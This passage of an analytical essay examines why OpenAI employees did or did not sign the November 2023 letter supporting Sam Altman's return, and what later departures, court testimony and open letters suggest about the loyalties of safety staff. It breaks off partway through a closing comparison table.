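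A later statement by other employees lends her some support. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI staff called for stronger whistleblower protections and said that many of them feared retaliation for raising concerns, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. However, they were writing more than six months after the staff letter, and about a different subject.

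On 29 November, Altman publicly thanked Leike, who had not signed the letter as of the last leak. This is evidence against the social-pressure explanation, but employees deciding on Monday the 20th could not have known he would do it. Thanking the head of a well-known team is also little indication of how a less prominent dissenter would be treated.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's refusal

Among named safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner has given the clearest account of the pressure to sign. He was on the Superalignment team from its start and has confirmed that he never signed. He explained why in June 2024 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, about two months after OpenAI fired him.

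By Monday morning, when the letter was circulating, Aschenbrenner thought it was probably right for the directors to resign, because they had lost too much credibility and trust with the employees. But he thought the letter "had issues", in particular that it "didn't call for an independent board", which he described as one of the basics of corporate governance. He did not sign, "despite pressure to do so". He did not say who pressured him or how.

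His objection does not quite match the letter, in which employees asked for two new lead independent directors. He may have misremembered the text after half a year, or he may have meant that adding two independent directors suggested by people who wanted Altman back would not make the whole board independent of Altman. That would have been a reasonable worry for a safety researcher, and the old directors had similar doubts about Taylor and Hurd.

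Patel suggested that about eight people had refused. Aschenbrenner agreed only that it was "Not that many people", and said he thought the most senior were Karpathy and Leike. Eight is probably too low, since even the highest reported count of signatures leaves 23 people who had not signed. The leaked lists cannot establish that Leike never signed, so the remark is useful as a teammate's account, though Aschenbrenner was speaking from memory.

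Other parts of the interview suggest why he might have needed more persuading than most. He said that going against the usual path as a student had taught him that "you don't have to conform to the Overton window", meaning the range of opinions that people around you find acceptable. He had also worked for a philanthropic foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose fraud came to light in November 2022. Afterwards he concluded that people, himself included, tend to excuse the behaviour of successful chief executives, and that character deserves close attention. He did not connect either lesson with the letter, but someone who had learned both was unlikely to sign just because everyone else had.

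He also had less money at stake that week than a longer-serving colleague. When OpenAI fired him the following spring, he was still just short of the date when his first equity would vest, so he presumably had nothing to sell in the December tender offer. OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million anyway, but he said he refused to sign the attached exit agreement because "Freedom is priceless".

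### His dismissal in 2024

Aschenbrenner told Patel that his dismissal began with a chat with a lawyer that quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how secure AGI research should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. The company's investigators then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and told him he was fired.

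OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking. When he and others asked what he had leaked, he said, the company identified a document on safety and security preparations that he had shared with three outside researchers. It considered a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 confidential. By his account, the company made three further complaints:

- he had received a formal warning over a memo, which he had sent to some of the directors, about how poorly OpenAI protected its secrets from foreign spies;
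- he had not been forthcoming in the investigation, because he did not at first remember who had received the document;
- he had discussed AI policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank, in ways the company disliked.

Aschenbrenner disputes most of this. He said that OpenAI's researchers routinely shared safety ideas with outsiders for feedback, that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing his own, and that the Superalignment team had already publicly announced a four-year planning horizon. He also said OpenAI told him that it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

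OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, so the fullest account of why it dismissed Aschenbrenner comes from Aschenbrenner himself. If the document was confidential, sharing it could have been enough to get him fired, whatever he had done in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that, if Aschenbrenner's account was true, the complaint about policy discussions sounded like the result of "a highly unsuccessful fishing expedition".

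Aschenbrenner mentioned his refusal to sign while listing ways he had probably annoyed people, but he did not claim that OpenAI fired him for it. He also said that the company had promoted him only a few months before firing him. That promotion may have come after the letter, which would be hard to reconcile with quick punishment of non-signers.

The lawyer's questions are stronger evidence. If Aschenbrenner remembers them correctly, the company still wanted to know, about five months later, what a junior member of the Superalignment team had done that weekend, and it treated the whole team's loyalty as uncertain. An employee who signed out of fear would have feared roughly this kind of scrutiny. The questions don't show how many employees felt that fear in November.

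Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy that he had taken the memo to the directors. He also said that someone in the personnel department called it unconstructive. He dated the memo to 2023 but did not say whether the warning came before the crisis. If it did, he refused to sign even though he already knew what could happen to an employee who went over the executives' heads to the board.

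### How a close team could resist the pressure

If social pressure explains the more than 700 signatures, it is odd that dozens of people didn't sign, and odder that so many of the well-known holdouts worked on the Superalignment team. The team's members worked under the same executives as everyone else and could read the same list of names.

The usual answer is that people care most about the opinion of those they work with. Granovetter allowed for this by considering crowds in which friends carry more weight than strangers. Suppose that a researcher signs once 70% of the people around her seem to have signed, but that she gives half the weight to her own team and half to the rest of the company. If 90% of the company has signed and none of her teammates has, the share she responds to is

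0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 90% = 45%,

and she does not sign. If half her teammates have signed, it becomes

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%,

and she does. A colleague with the same threshold who gives her team no special weight sees 90% and signs at once. A close team can therefore hold out while the company around it signs, but it can also give way quickly once a few members do.

A manager's example would have strengthened the effect, because an employee who feared retaliation had to worry first about their own boss. A researcher who reported to Leike could decline to sign without defying him, but people who worked for Weng or Brundage could not.

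The lists only partly fit this account, since even people who shared a manager made different choices. Shelter within a team may have made refusing easier, but it doesn't explain who refused. The account would also fit any outcome if every signature counted as evidence of pressure and every missing name as evidence of shelter from it. Testing it would require knowing whom each researcher talked to on Sunday night and Monday, and nobody has published that.

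A close team can also shelter its members from pressure to sign, but this only matters if some of them don't want to. If everyone on a team had liked the letter, they would have signed as quickly as the rest of the company, however close they were. So at least some of the researchers who held out must have had their own reason for not wanting to sign.

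## Testing the four explanations against one another

Money, loyalty, distrust of the board, and social pressure can each explain why more than 95% of the company signed the letter, so the total does not help to choose between them. But the explanations imply different things about who would sign first and how signers would talk and behave after the crisis.

### What each explanation predicts

The table splits loyalty in two, because a researcher could want to save OpenAI's safety work without any attachment to Altman.

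| Explanation | Who should sign | When | What signers should say and do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Employees with vested equity, on any team | Early, because the sale already seemed to depend on Altman | Sell in the tender offer and stay while more equity vests |
| Loyalty to Altman | People who had worked closely with him | Early, before most colleagues | Go on defending him |
| Loyalty to the mission | Safety staff who expected OpenAI to collapse without him | Once collapse looked likely | Criticise him if they see cause, and leave if the safety work ends |
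| Distrust of the board | People who had heard no convincing reason for the firing | Early, because the complaint was older than the letter | Go on criticising how the directors acted |
| Social pressure | People whose managers and teammates had signed | Late, once the list was long | Admit to the pressure, or turn on Altman after leaving |

Many of these predictions are the same. Anyone who signed for money, out of loyalty to Altman or in anger at the directors could have done so in the first hours. Late signing fits both social pressure and the mission argument, because each new name made a collapse more likely and the remaining holdouts more conspicuous. Later criticism of Altman also fits both. The two explanations differ in what the person feared that night, which was either being one of the few who had not signed or the end of OpenAI's safety work.

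Timing is not a useful test of the four explanations because the first wave of signatures took hours rather than days. Whether someone signed in that wave probably depended as much on being awake at 3 a.m. as on conviction. The trial exhibits in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* include a text that Altman sent Murati shortly before midnight on Sunday, urging her to get "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". At 1:16 a.m. Murati was still checking the wording with Nadella. Soon after 4 a.m. she told Kevin Scott of Microsoft that the letter had nearly 500 signatures.

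The same exhibits strengthen two of the explanations. Murati's draft said that Microsoft had promised everyone a job "with the same compensation". She told Nadella that the organisers were removing this from the public document and passing it on privately, and the signed letter mentions only positions. The organisers evidently thought that pay mattered to the people they were asking. They were also passing on the promise before Nadella confirmed it to Murati in writing, which he did after seven, when about two-thirds of the company had signed.

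In the other message, sent on Sunday evening, Altman asked Murati whether the directors wanted OpenAI's intellectual property to go to Anthropic, and added that this was "what team thinks". Altman was not a neutral source on staff opinion, but if he was right, some employees suspected the directors of favouring a rival years before Sutskever testified about the merger talks.

### What signers have said about their choice

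Few safety researchers have publicly explained their decisions. Rosie Campbell gave the most useful explanation in May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury that she had signed only because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to be devoted to safety. She had understood that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

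Her reasoning is close to the mission argument, and she had to make the choice herself. She signed a threat to join Microsoft in order to avoid joining it. She cared less about the promised computing power than that argument would suggest. The Mendocino Voice reported that under cross-examination she called such resources "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She had also worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, which suggests that she didn't sign mainly to remove those predecessors.

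Campbell was speaking two and a half years later, after leaving a company that she thought was abandoning its commitment to safety, and she was a witness for Musk, who accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. Citing safety as a motive suited them both. But she also testified that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. And the fear she described was real at the time, at least among OpenAI's leaders. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

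Campbell signed the letter, but her name is not on the 667-name list. Either she signed after that version leaked or the organisers were slow to add her. A name's absence from that list therefore doesn't prove that the person refused to sign.

Sutskever and Murati also testified that they had feared a collapse. The three may not have formed that fear independently, though, because Murati and her fellow executives were telling others that weekend that the company could not survive without Altman.

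If social pressure led people to sign, some signers would have hidden their doubts about Altman and voiced them later, but later criticism can also reflect a change of mind. Todor Markov was among the first 505 signers and now works at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). In a 2025 court declaration against Altman, quoted by The Decoder, he attributed his poor opinion of Altman to "this course of events". He was referring to 2024, when Altman denied knowing about the exit agreements and documents bearing Altman's signature then surfaced. Markov apparently did not think so badly of Altman in November 2023, and if so, he was not hiding that opinion when he signed.

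Markov was supporting a brief in which twelve former employees alleged that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people worried about safety. Some recruits reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted that structure. This makes a mission motive more believable, since they had already chosen their employer for that reason. The same motive also gave them a reason not to sign, because the letter attacked the directors who provided the nonprofit oversight they had joined for.

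There is little evidence of why Steven Adler, Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe and Joshua Achiam signed, beyond the signatures themselves. All six worked on safety or close to it, so they may have shared Campbell's reason, but they may also have been influenced by the tender offer or by seeing their colleagues sign.

### What is known about the non-signers

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the clearest explanation of any non-signer when he said he objected to the letter's terms. The evidence for the other non-signers' reasons is mostly what they did afterwards.

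Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement, which put at risk equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Someone willing to take that risk was unlikely to have signed the letter the previous November for a small expected gain. But he may have lost confidence in OpenAI after the crisis, so his reason for quitting does not show what he thought of the letter.

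William Saunders is a better test of the financial explanation. According to Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety, and the Right* (2024), he worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2021 until February 2024. By the time of the crisis he had been there nearly three years, long enough to have equity to sell in the December tender offer, but he had not signed by the last leak. In June 2024 he helped write an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about the risks of AI.

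Leo Gao endorsed Leike's call for the directors to resign and is not among the people known to have left OpenAI by September 2024. Carroll Wainwright was missing from the last leaked list of signatories and had left by September 2024. These facts are weak evidence about either man's reasons.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* said that Leike, Saunders, Kokotajlo and others might have signed a later version, but that they would then have been among the last to sign. The second claim goes a little too far, because the organisers were slow to add names.

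### Who had left by September 2024

People also act on opinions they never explain, for instance by leaving a company. In late September 2024, Murati and two other senior signers resigned at the same time. By an outside count of publicly known departures, 56 people who had been full-time employees during the crisis had left by then.

| Status on the leaked lists | Employees | Known to have left | Share |
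|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first 505 names | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Added by the last leak | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
| Everyone on the last leaked list | 702 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Not on the last leaked list | 68 | 19 | 27.9% |

People missing from the last list had therefore left at about five times the signers' rate (27.9 / 5.3 ≈ 5.3).

The first two rows bear on the threshold model. If late signers had mostly been reluctant people who gave in as the list grew, they might have been more likely than early signers to leave once the pressure ended. Thirteen of the 197 late signers left, compared with about nine if they had left at the early signers' rate. A difference of four people is too small to mean much, especially when the order of the names is so uncertain.

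Ten months later, only about one in nineteen of all signers was known to have left, which also makes it harder to believe that hundreds of them secretly opposed Altman's return. But unvested equity gave even unhappy employees a reason to stay, and many people work for a chief executive they dislike.

### Why the gap does not show that OpenAI punished non-signers

Aschenbrenner's case makes it natural to suspect punishment. Zvi listed Aschenbrenner's missing signature among the things he had done before OpenAI fired him. We can't confirm this suspicion from the tally, because several other causes would have produced a similar gap.

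The departure counts are lower bounds, and a well-known alignment researcher's exit is much easier to notice than a salesperson's. If the count found every departure among the 68 people missing from the last leaked list of signers but only half of those among the 702 on it, the signers' true departure rate would be 74 out of 702, or 10.5%, and the ratio between the two groups' rates would fall to 2.7. Two of the 19 people who left from the group of 68 may have been contractors, who apparently could not sign the letter. Without those two, the group's departure rate is 25%. At least half of the 68 also seem to have signed after the last leak, so not all of them were refusers.

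A larger problem is that 11 of the 19 non-signers who left belonged to the Superalignment team or worked closely with it. OpenAI dissolved that team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Without those 11 and Gao, who stayed, 8 of 56 non-signers left, or 14%. Eight of the signers who left also came from the team or its close collaborators, and without them the signers' departure rate is 29 out of 694, or 4.2%. The ratio between the two rates drops from about five to a little over three. The eight remaining non-signers who left include a recruiter, an accountant and a marketer, and a few of them may already have been about to leave.

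*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has twelve authors, which allows the same comparison within the team. Six of them signed the letter. Five are on the 667-name list, and the sixth, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, signed between the second and third leaks. By September 2024, three of the six signers had left, as had four of the other six. Counting only the names on the list makes the difference look larger, with two of five signers gone and five of the other seven. Among people who did the same work, signing hardly predicted who left.

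Breaking up a team can drive people out whether they signed or not. When OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team at the end of 2024, about half of its members left instead of taking another job there, according to Campbell, who had signed the letter and was among those who left. That is well above the 27.9% departure rate that looked suspicious among the non-signers.

Some of the letter's most prominent supporters left nearly as often. Of the 24 mostly senior people in the opening group on the 667-name list, at least six had gone by late September 2024: Murati, Sutskever, Bob McGrew, John Schulman, Barret Zoph and Diane Yoon. That is 25%. (Three of them resigned together, so the figure would have been half as high a few days earlier.)

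Discontent may have caused people both to hold back in November and to leave later. An invented example shows that this alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 100 of the 770 employees were unhappy with OpenAI's direction, and that 45 of them had not signed by the last leak, along with 23 of the 670 others. Now suppose that 40% of the unhappy employees and 2% of the rest later left, whether or not they had signed. The departure rate among people missing from the list would be

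(0.40 × 45 + 0.02 × 23) / 68 ≈ 27%,

and among signers it would be

(0.40 × 55 + 0.02 × 647) / 702 ≈ 5%.

These rates, calculated for a company that punished nobody, almost exactly match the observed ones. OpenAI could still have held a missing signature against particular people. The lawyer's questions to Aschenbrenner about the crisis are better evidence of that than any departure rate.

### Which explanations fit which groups

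For the safety researchers who signed, the mission argument has the best direct support. Campbell gave it as her only reason, and Sutskever's testimony partly matches it. Greed alone doesn't seem to explain either signature, since Campbell later left when she could no longer do the safety work she wanted, and Sutskever had voted to remove Altman despite the size of his own stake. But evidence from two people gives little basis for conclusions about Brundage, Adler or Ngo.

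Money and social pressure are still the most likely reasons much of the rest of the company signed, and employees there admitted to both. Both probably influenced safety staff too. But money does not explain why Saunders didn't sign when both longer-serving and newer colleagues did, and pressure from the wider company does not explain why the holdouts were concentrated around Leike.

Distrust of the board was widespread, and both Leike and Aschenbrenner shared it, so it poorly predicts who signed. Personal loyalty to Altman fits the senior researchers who quit on Friday night better than it fits any of the safety researchers who have since explained why they signed.

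The remaining explanation for not signing is that researchers objected to something about the letter, and a sympathetic team made it easier to act on that objection. Aschenbrenner objected to its terms. Others might have objected to Altman, to Microsoft or to the threat to resign, and some may have had no objection but been asleep.

### The evidence that would decide the rest

A complete list of signatures with times would help most, provided it recorded when each person asked to sign, not when an organiser typed the name. If pressure mattered most, signatures should cluster soon after a manager signed. If fear of collapse mattered most, signatures from across teams should cluster after news that made collapse more likely, such as Shear's appointment or the Microsoft offer.

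Internal messages could show what people heard before they decided whether to sign. The few texts that emerged from Musk's lawsuit show that Altman urged Murati to organise a petition and that its organisers privately passed on a promise about pay, but those texts come from the top of the company. Messages among the Superalignment team on Sunday night would show whether its members agreed to wait and whether anyone warned them about being left off the list.

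A survey would have to be anonymous. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, for allegedly sharing information with an outside safety organisation. They disputed the dismissals in an open letter, covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, and wrote that the company's communications had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Current employees with that fear would answer questions about Altman cautiously, even in an anonymous survey.

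Political scientists use list experiments to measure sensitive motives without anyone having to admit to them. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I signed mainly because my colleagues had." If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of the staff signed mainly for that reason. With several hundred respondents, this would give a usable estimate for the company. It would not work for the 30 or so people on long-term safety, because with 15 in each half, chance alone could easily shift the result by 30 percentage points. Learning their reasons would take confidential interviews with each of them.

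## What the letter showed about the allegiances of safety staff

OpenAI's directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they relied on employees to train and test models. To hold out against Altman, they needed some employees to keep working under his successor, and the safety staff were the most likely to do so. But most of them probably signed the letter against the directors.

Safety researchers may side with their employer when it matters, which would make them useless as a check on it. Or they may have been loyal to safety but seen no reason to be loyal to a board that would not explain itself. They may also have had no common allegiance, since the Superalignment team and the rest of the safety staff behaved differently. The letter alone can't show which explanation is right, because signing it required so little sacrifice, though some of the same people later made choices that required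 more.

### Siding with the employer

Sutskever, Weng and Brundage signed the letter, and even Leike called for the directors to resign. If a few respected researchers had publicly agreed to stay instead, they would have weakened the threat that everyone would leave.

Researchers could have come to side with the company in good faith. OpenAI paid them, supplied their computing power and employed many of the people whose judgement they trusted. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that majority opinion and incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside an AI company. He was not surprised that the companies conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race to AGI. A researcher who believed that about OpenAI would sincerely see a threat to the company as a threat to safety, which is close to the mission argument for signing.

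Equity is one of those incentives. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company and still held OpenAI equity he couldn't sell. He called it "this huge proportion of my net worth" and said he was stressed about what would happen to it, but he suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. If he is right, few of them consciously consider their equity when making judgements, but it could still make some conclusions more comfortable than others. This is only his impression, and he was not talking about safety.

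The safety staff sided with their colleagues and the executives against the directors, who legally controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's employees forced out most of the directors within five days and could, in principle, do the same to Altman. But only about 30 of the 770 worked on long-term safety, and a threat by 30 people to resign would have been much easier to ignore. To force out Altman, they would have needed the engineers and salespeople who signed with them in November.

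### Loyalty to safety but not to the board

The directors accused Altman without giving an example, and they never asked the safety staff to choose between safety and the company. A researcher who refused to support the firing on that basis was asking for evidence, as a safety researcher should. Backing a board's every decision without evidence would be as poor a check as backing a chief executive's. Rosie Campbell testified that she signed because she thought Microsoft would be worse for safety, which fits this view well.

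The staff did not hold both sides to the same standard of evidence. The directors provided no documents to support their accusation against Altman, and the executives provided none to support their warning that OpenAI would fall apart without him. Most employees rejected the accusation and acted on the warning. They had some reason to, because they could see colleagues preparing to leave but could not see what Altman had told the directors. Still, a researcher whose only loyalty was to safety might have asked for a week's delay before helping to remove the board.

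If silence was the problem, safety staff should have been more willing to act against OpenAI once they had specific reasons.

### No common allegiance

Safety staff had quite different jobs. Weng's team made products safer to use, so its work depended on OpenAI having products, which may well have encouraged loyalty to the company. The Superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not exist yet. Its members might one day need the company to delay or abandon a model, which may well have encouraged them to support a board with the power to block it.

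The leaked lists only roughly fit the idea that the letter exposed two camps, since some colleagues on the same team made different choices about signing. If there were two camps, they should have kept behaving differently afterwards.

### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, six months after the crisis. Leike explained his reasons in posts on 17 May, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes without enough computing power for its research. He also wrote that safety culture and processes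 had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike's reasons fit loyalty to safety much better than loyalty to OpenAI. He objected to decisions about his own team's work, which he knew firsthand, whereas in November he couldn't check the accusation against Altman. By July 2026 he was working for Anthropic, so he had not turned against AI companies in general.

Sutskever's parting message was much warmer. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki. People often praise an employer when they leave, so the message is weak evidence of his loyalties. His testimony two years later was far more critical.

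By August 2024, according to Kokotajlo, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". This is his own count, not OpenAI's, but the named departures broadly support it. At least 16 people who had worked on safety or closely related policy had left by then, including those OpenAI had dismissed. His figures imply about 14 departures, so he was presumably counting a somewhat different group.

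Seven of those 16 had signed the staff letter: Sutskever, Schulman, Markov, Izmailov, Lowe, Kirchner and Bills. The other nine were missing from the last leaked list: Leike, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Burda, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe. Signing does not seem to have marked out the people loyal to OpenAI, since several of the seven had left within nine months. Schulman, who took over the alignment work when Leike resigned in May, was gone by August.

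At least one non-signer, Kokotajlo, was already losing faith in OpenAI when the letter reached him. He had considered leaving before the crisis and later wished he had. He said the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal", because there was no turning back after it.

Resigning showed that these researchers were not simply loyal to OpenAI, but it was a poor way to restrain the company because each departure left fewer critics inside. Kokotajlo said that people focused on AGI safety were being marginalized, and that staff who tried to publish research on its risks faced a "chilling effect". OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. That year it also created a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

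Staying at OpenAI also does not show that a researcher had sided with the company. Kokotajlo had friends still working on AGI safety there, and some people from the dissolved Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist, saw the agreement that the company asked departing staff to sign. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

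The silence of someone who left in those months is therefore weak evidence of contentment. When people asked William Saunders why he had resigned that February, he replied "no comment". In September he told a US Senate committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024). He may have had other reasons for waiting, but anyone judging his loyalties in March would have had almost no evidence.

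Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents cast doubt on the second claim by showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. OpenAI also sent the memo to current employees, and a spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company was "incredibly sorry".

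OpenAI changed the policy within a week of Piper's report, while employees were raising concerns about it. This somewhat supports the view that staff will challenge the company once they have specific facts. But the facts concerned their own equity, so employees in every role, including alignment researchers, had a personal reason to object.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign before any of this became public. Time put the equity he risked at about $2 million. If that was 85% of his family's net worth, as he estimated, losing it would have left them with about

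$2 million / 0.85 − $2 million ≈ $350,000.

In the invented example used earlier, a researcher who declined to sign the staff letter gave up between $200 and $2,000 in expected value. Kokotajlo risked at least a thousand times as much when he refused to sign the exit agreement so that he could stay free to criticise the company. He didn't know that OpenAI would later promise not to cancel anyone's units. His refusal is the clearest evidence that at least one safety researcher would not side with OpenAI for money. It can't show how common such researchers were, because someone who signed the agreement and kept quiet would not have made the news.

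### "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their vested equity;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
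- a culture in which staff can also raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The second request would have been useful in 2023, when, according to Toner, two executives hesitated to complain to the board about Altman. An anonymous way to raise concerns might have given the board evidence from more people.

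The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" like OpenAI's were not enough to change this. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable while governments did not. They accepted one argument against relying on safety staff, that incentives and confidentiality keep insiders quiet, and proposed making it safer for insiders to speak.

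All four current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Of the named signatories, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright are known to have been at OpenAI during the November 2023 crisis, and all three were missing from the last leaked list of people who signed the staff letter backing Altman. This is the best evidence of a lasting difference between those who signed the staff letter and those who didn't, but it comes from three people, and a larger group of former employees soon made that difference less clear.

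### Signers who petitioned against OpenAI in 2025

In April 2025 more than 30 people asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop an OpenAI restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) lists the nine former employees among them. Four of them, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe and Anish Tondwalkar, had signed the 2023 letter backing Altman. Kokotajlo and Girish Sastry had not signed it by the time it last leaked. The other three were Jacob Hilton, Scott Aaronson and Nisan Stiennon.

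The petitioners argued that ending nonprofit control would breach the duty owed to the public and strip the two attorneys general of their power to oversee the company. OpenAI replied that the change would strengthen the nonprofit, and its spokesperson said some of these former employees now worked at Anthropic, which had a structure similar to the one proposed. The petition's organisers answered that none of the nine former employees worked there.

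Adler, Krueger, Lowe and Tondwalkar could have kept the same values even though they appear to have changed sides. Their request for different directors in 2023 was compatible with their request in 2025 that the nonprofit keep its power. The stakes had also changed. In 2023 a researcher could accept Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise collapse. Blocking the restructuring in 2025 would have been expensive, because the company needed it to secure all of a $40 billion funding round, but it did not threaten a mass departure of staff within days.

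The signers had also learned more in the meantime, including the terms of the exit agreements and Leike's account of his team's shortage of computing power. Markov turned against Altman because of the exit agreements, whereas Campbell had doubted the new directors from the start. Probably some signers changed their views because of new facts, while others were now free to voice doubts they had always had.

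All nine spoke after leaving, when they no longer risked losing their jobs or offending a manager, though some former employees still hold equity. The petition shows that signing the staff letter did not commit anyone to supporting Altman permanently. It is weaker evidence of what Adler or Krueger would have done if the same dispute had arisen while they worked at OpenAI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

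In July 2026 a much larger group of serving employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. "Pacing the Frontier" warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the most advanced work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

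*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories, made on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatures, 330 of them from OpenAI. The list includes people who had disagreed about the 2023 letter. Joshua Achiam and Bowen Baker had signed for Altman, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar had been missing from the last leaked list of the 2023 letter's signatories, and all four were still at OpenAI. Leike, Markov and Kirchner signed as employees of Anthropic. This counts against a lasting split between two camps, although the text they all signed was mild enough for people with different views to accept.

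Gao and Achiam had different views. Gao wrote in a comment that companies were in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Achiam thought the idea deserved serious consideration but hoped the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

The statement is a poor test of whether safety staff will oppose their employers, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI as agreeing that the world might one day need to pace AI development. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the government to solve a problem that their employers said no company could solve alone.

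Of the later letter's 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) were anonymous. Some may have signed before they knew their employer's position, or may have feared strangers online more than their managers. About 3.3% of OpenAI's staff signed, by a rough count that Zvi reproduces, compared with over 95% in 2023. The two percentages are hard to compare because OpenAI had grown to more than 10,000 people, the count dates from the first evening, and nobody was trying to save the company from collapse that week.

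### Serving staff who opposed OpenAI

The clearest recent conflict between OpenAI and its current staff concerned military work. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to refuse the same demands (covered in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so the OpenAI signatories were not yet opposing him.

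Then OpenAI agreed to a deal with the Pentagon, hours after the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Gao, who still worked on alignment at OpenAI, publicly questioned whether the contract provided robust safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Altman was publicly defending the deal that same weekend. Gao was still at OpenAI when he signed "Pacing the Frontier" almost five months later, so he had not lost his job for dissenting.

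OpenAI renegotiated the terms within days. In another report, Fortune (2026) described a backlash from inside and outside the company, so it is hard to say how much the staff's objections contributed. Some employees still wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. They were asking Altman's management for evidence they could check, much as the signatories of 2023 had asked the board.

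This opposition also included staff who didn't work on safety. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned over the Pentagon deal on what she called "principle", worked on robotics and hardware, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

The table compares the five letters by how many serving OpenAI employees signed and where the company's leaders stood.

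| Letter | Serving OpenAI employees who signed | Position of OpenAI's leaders |
|---|---|---|
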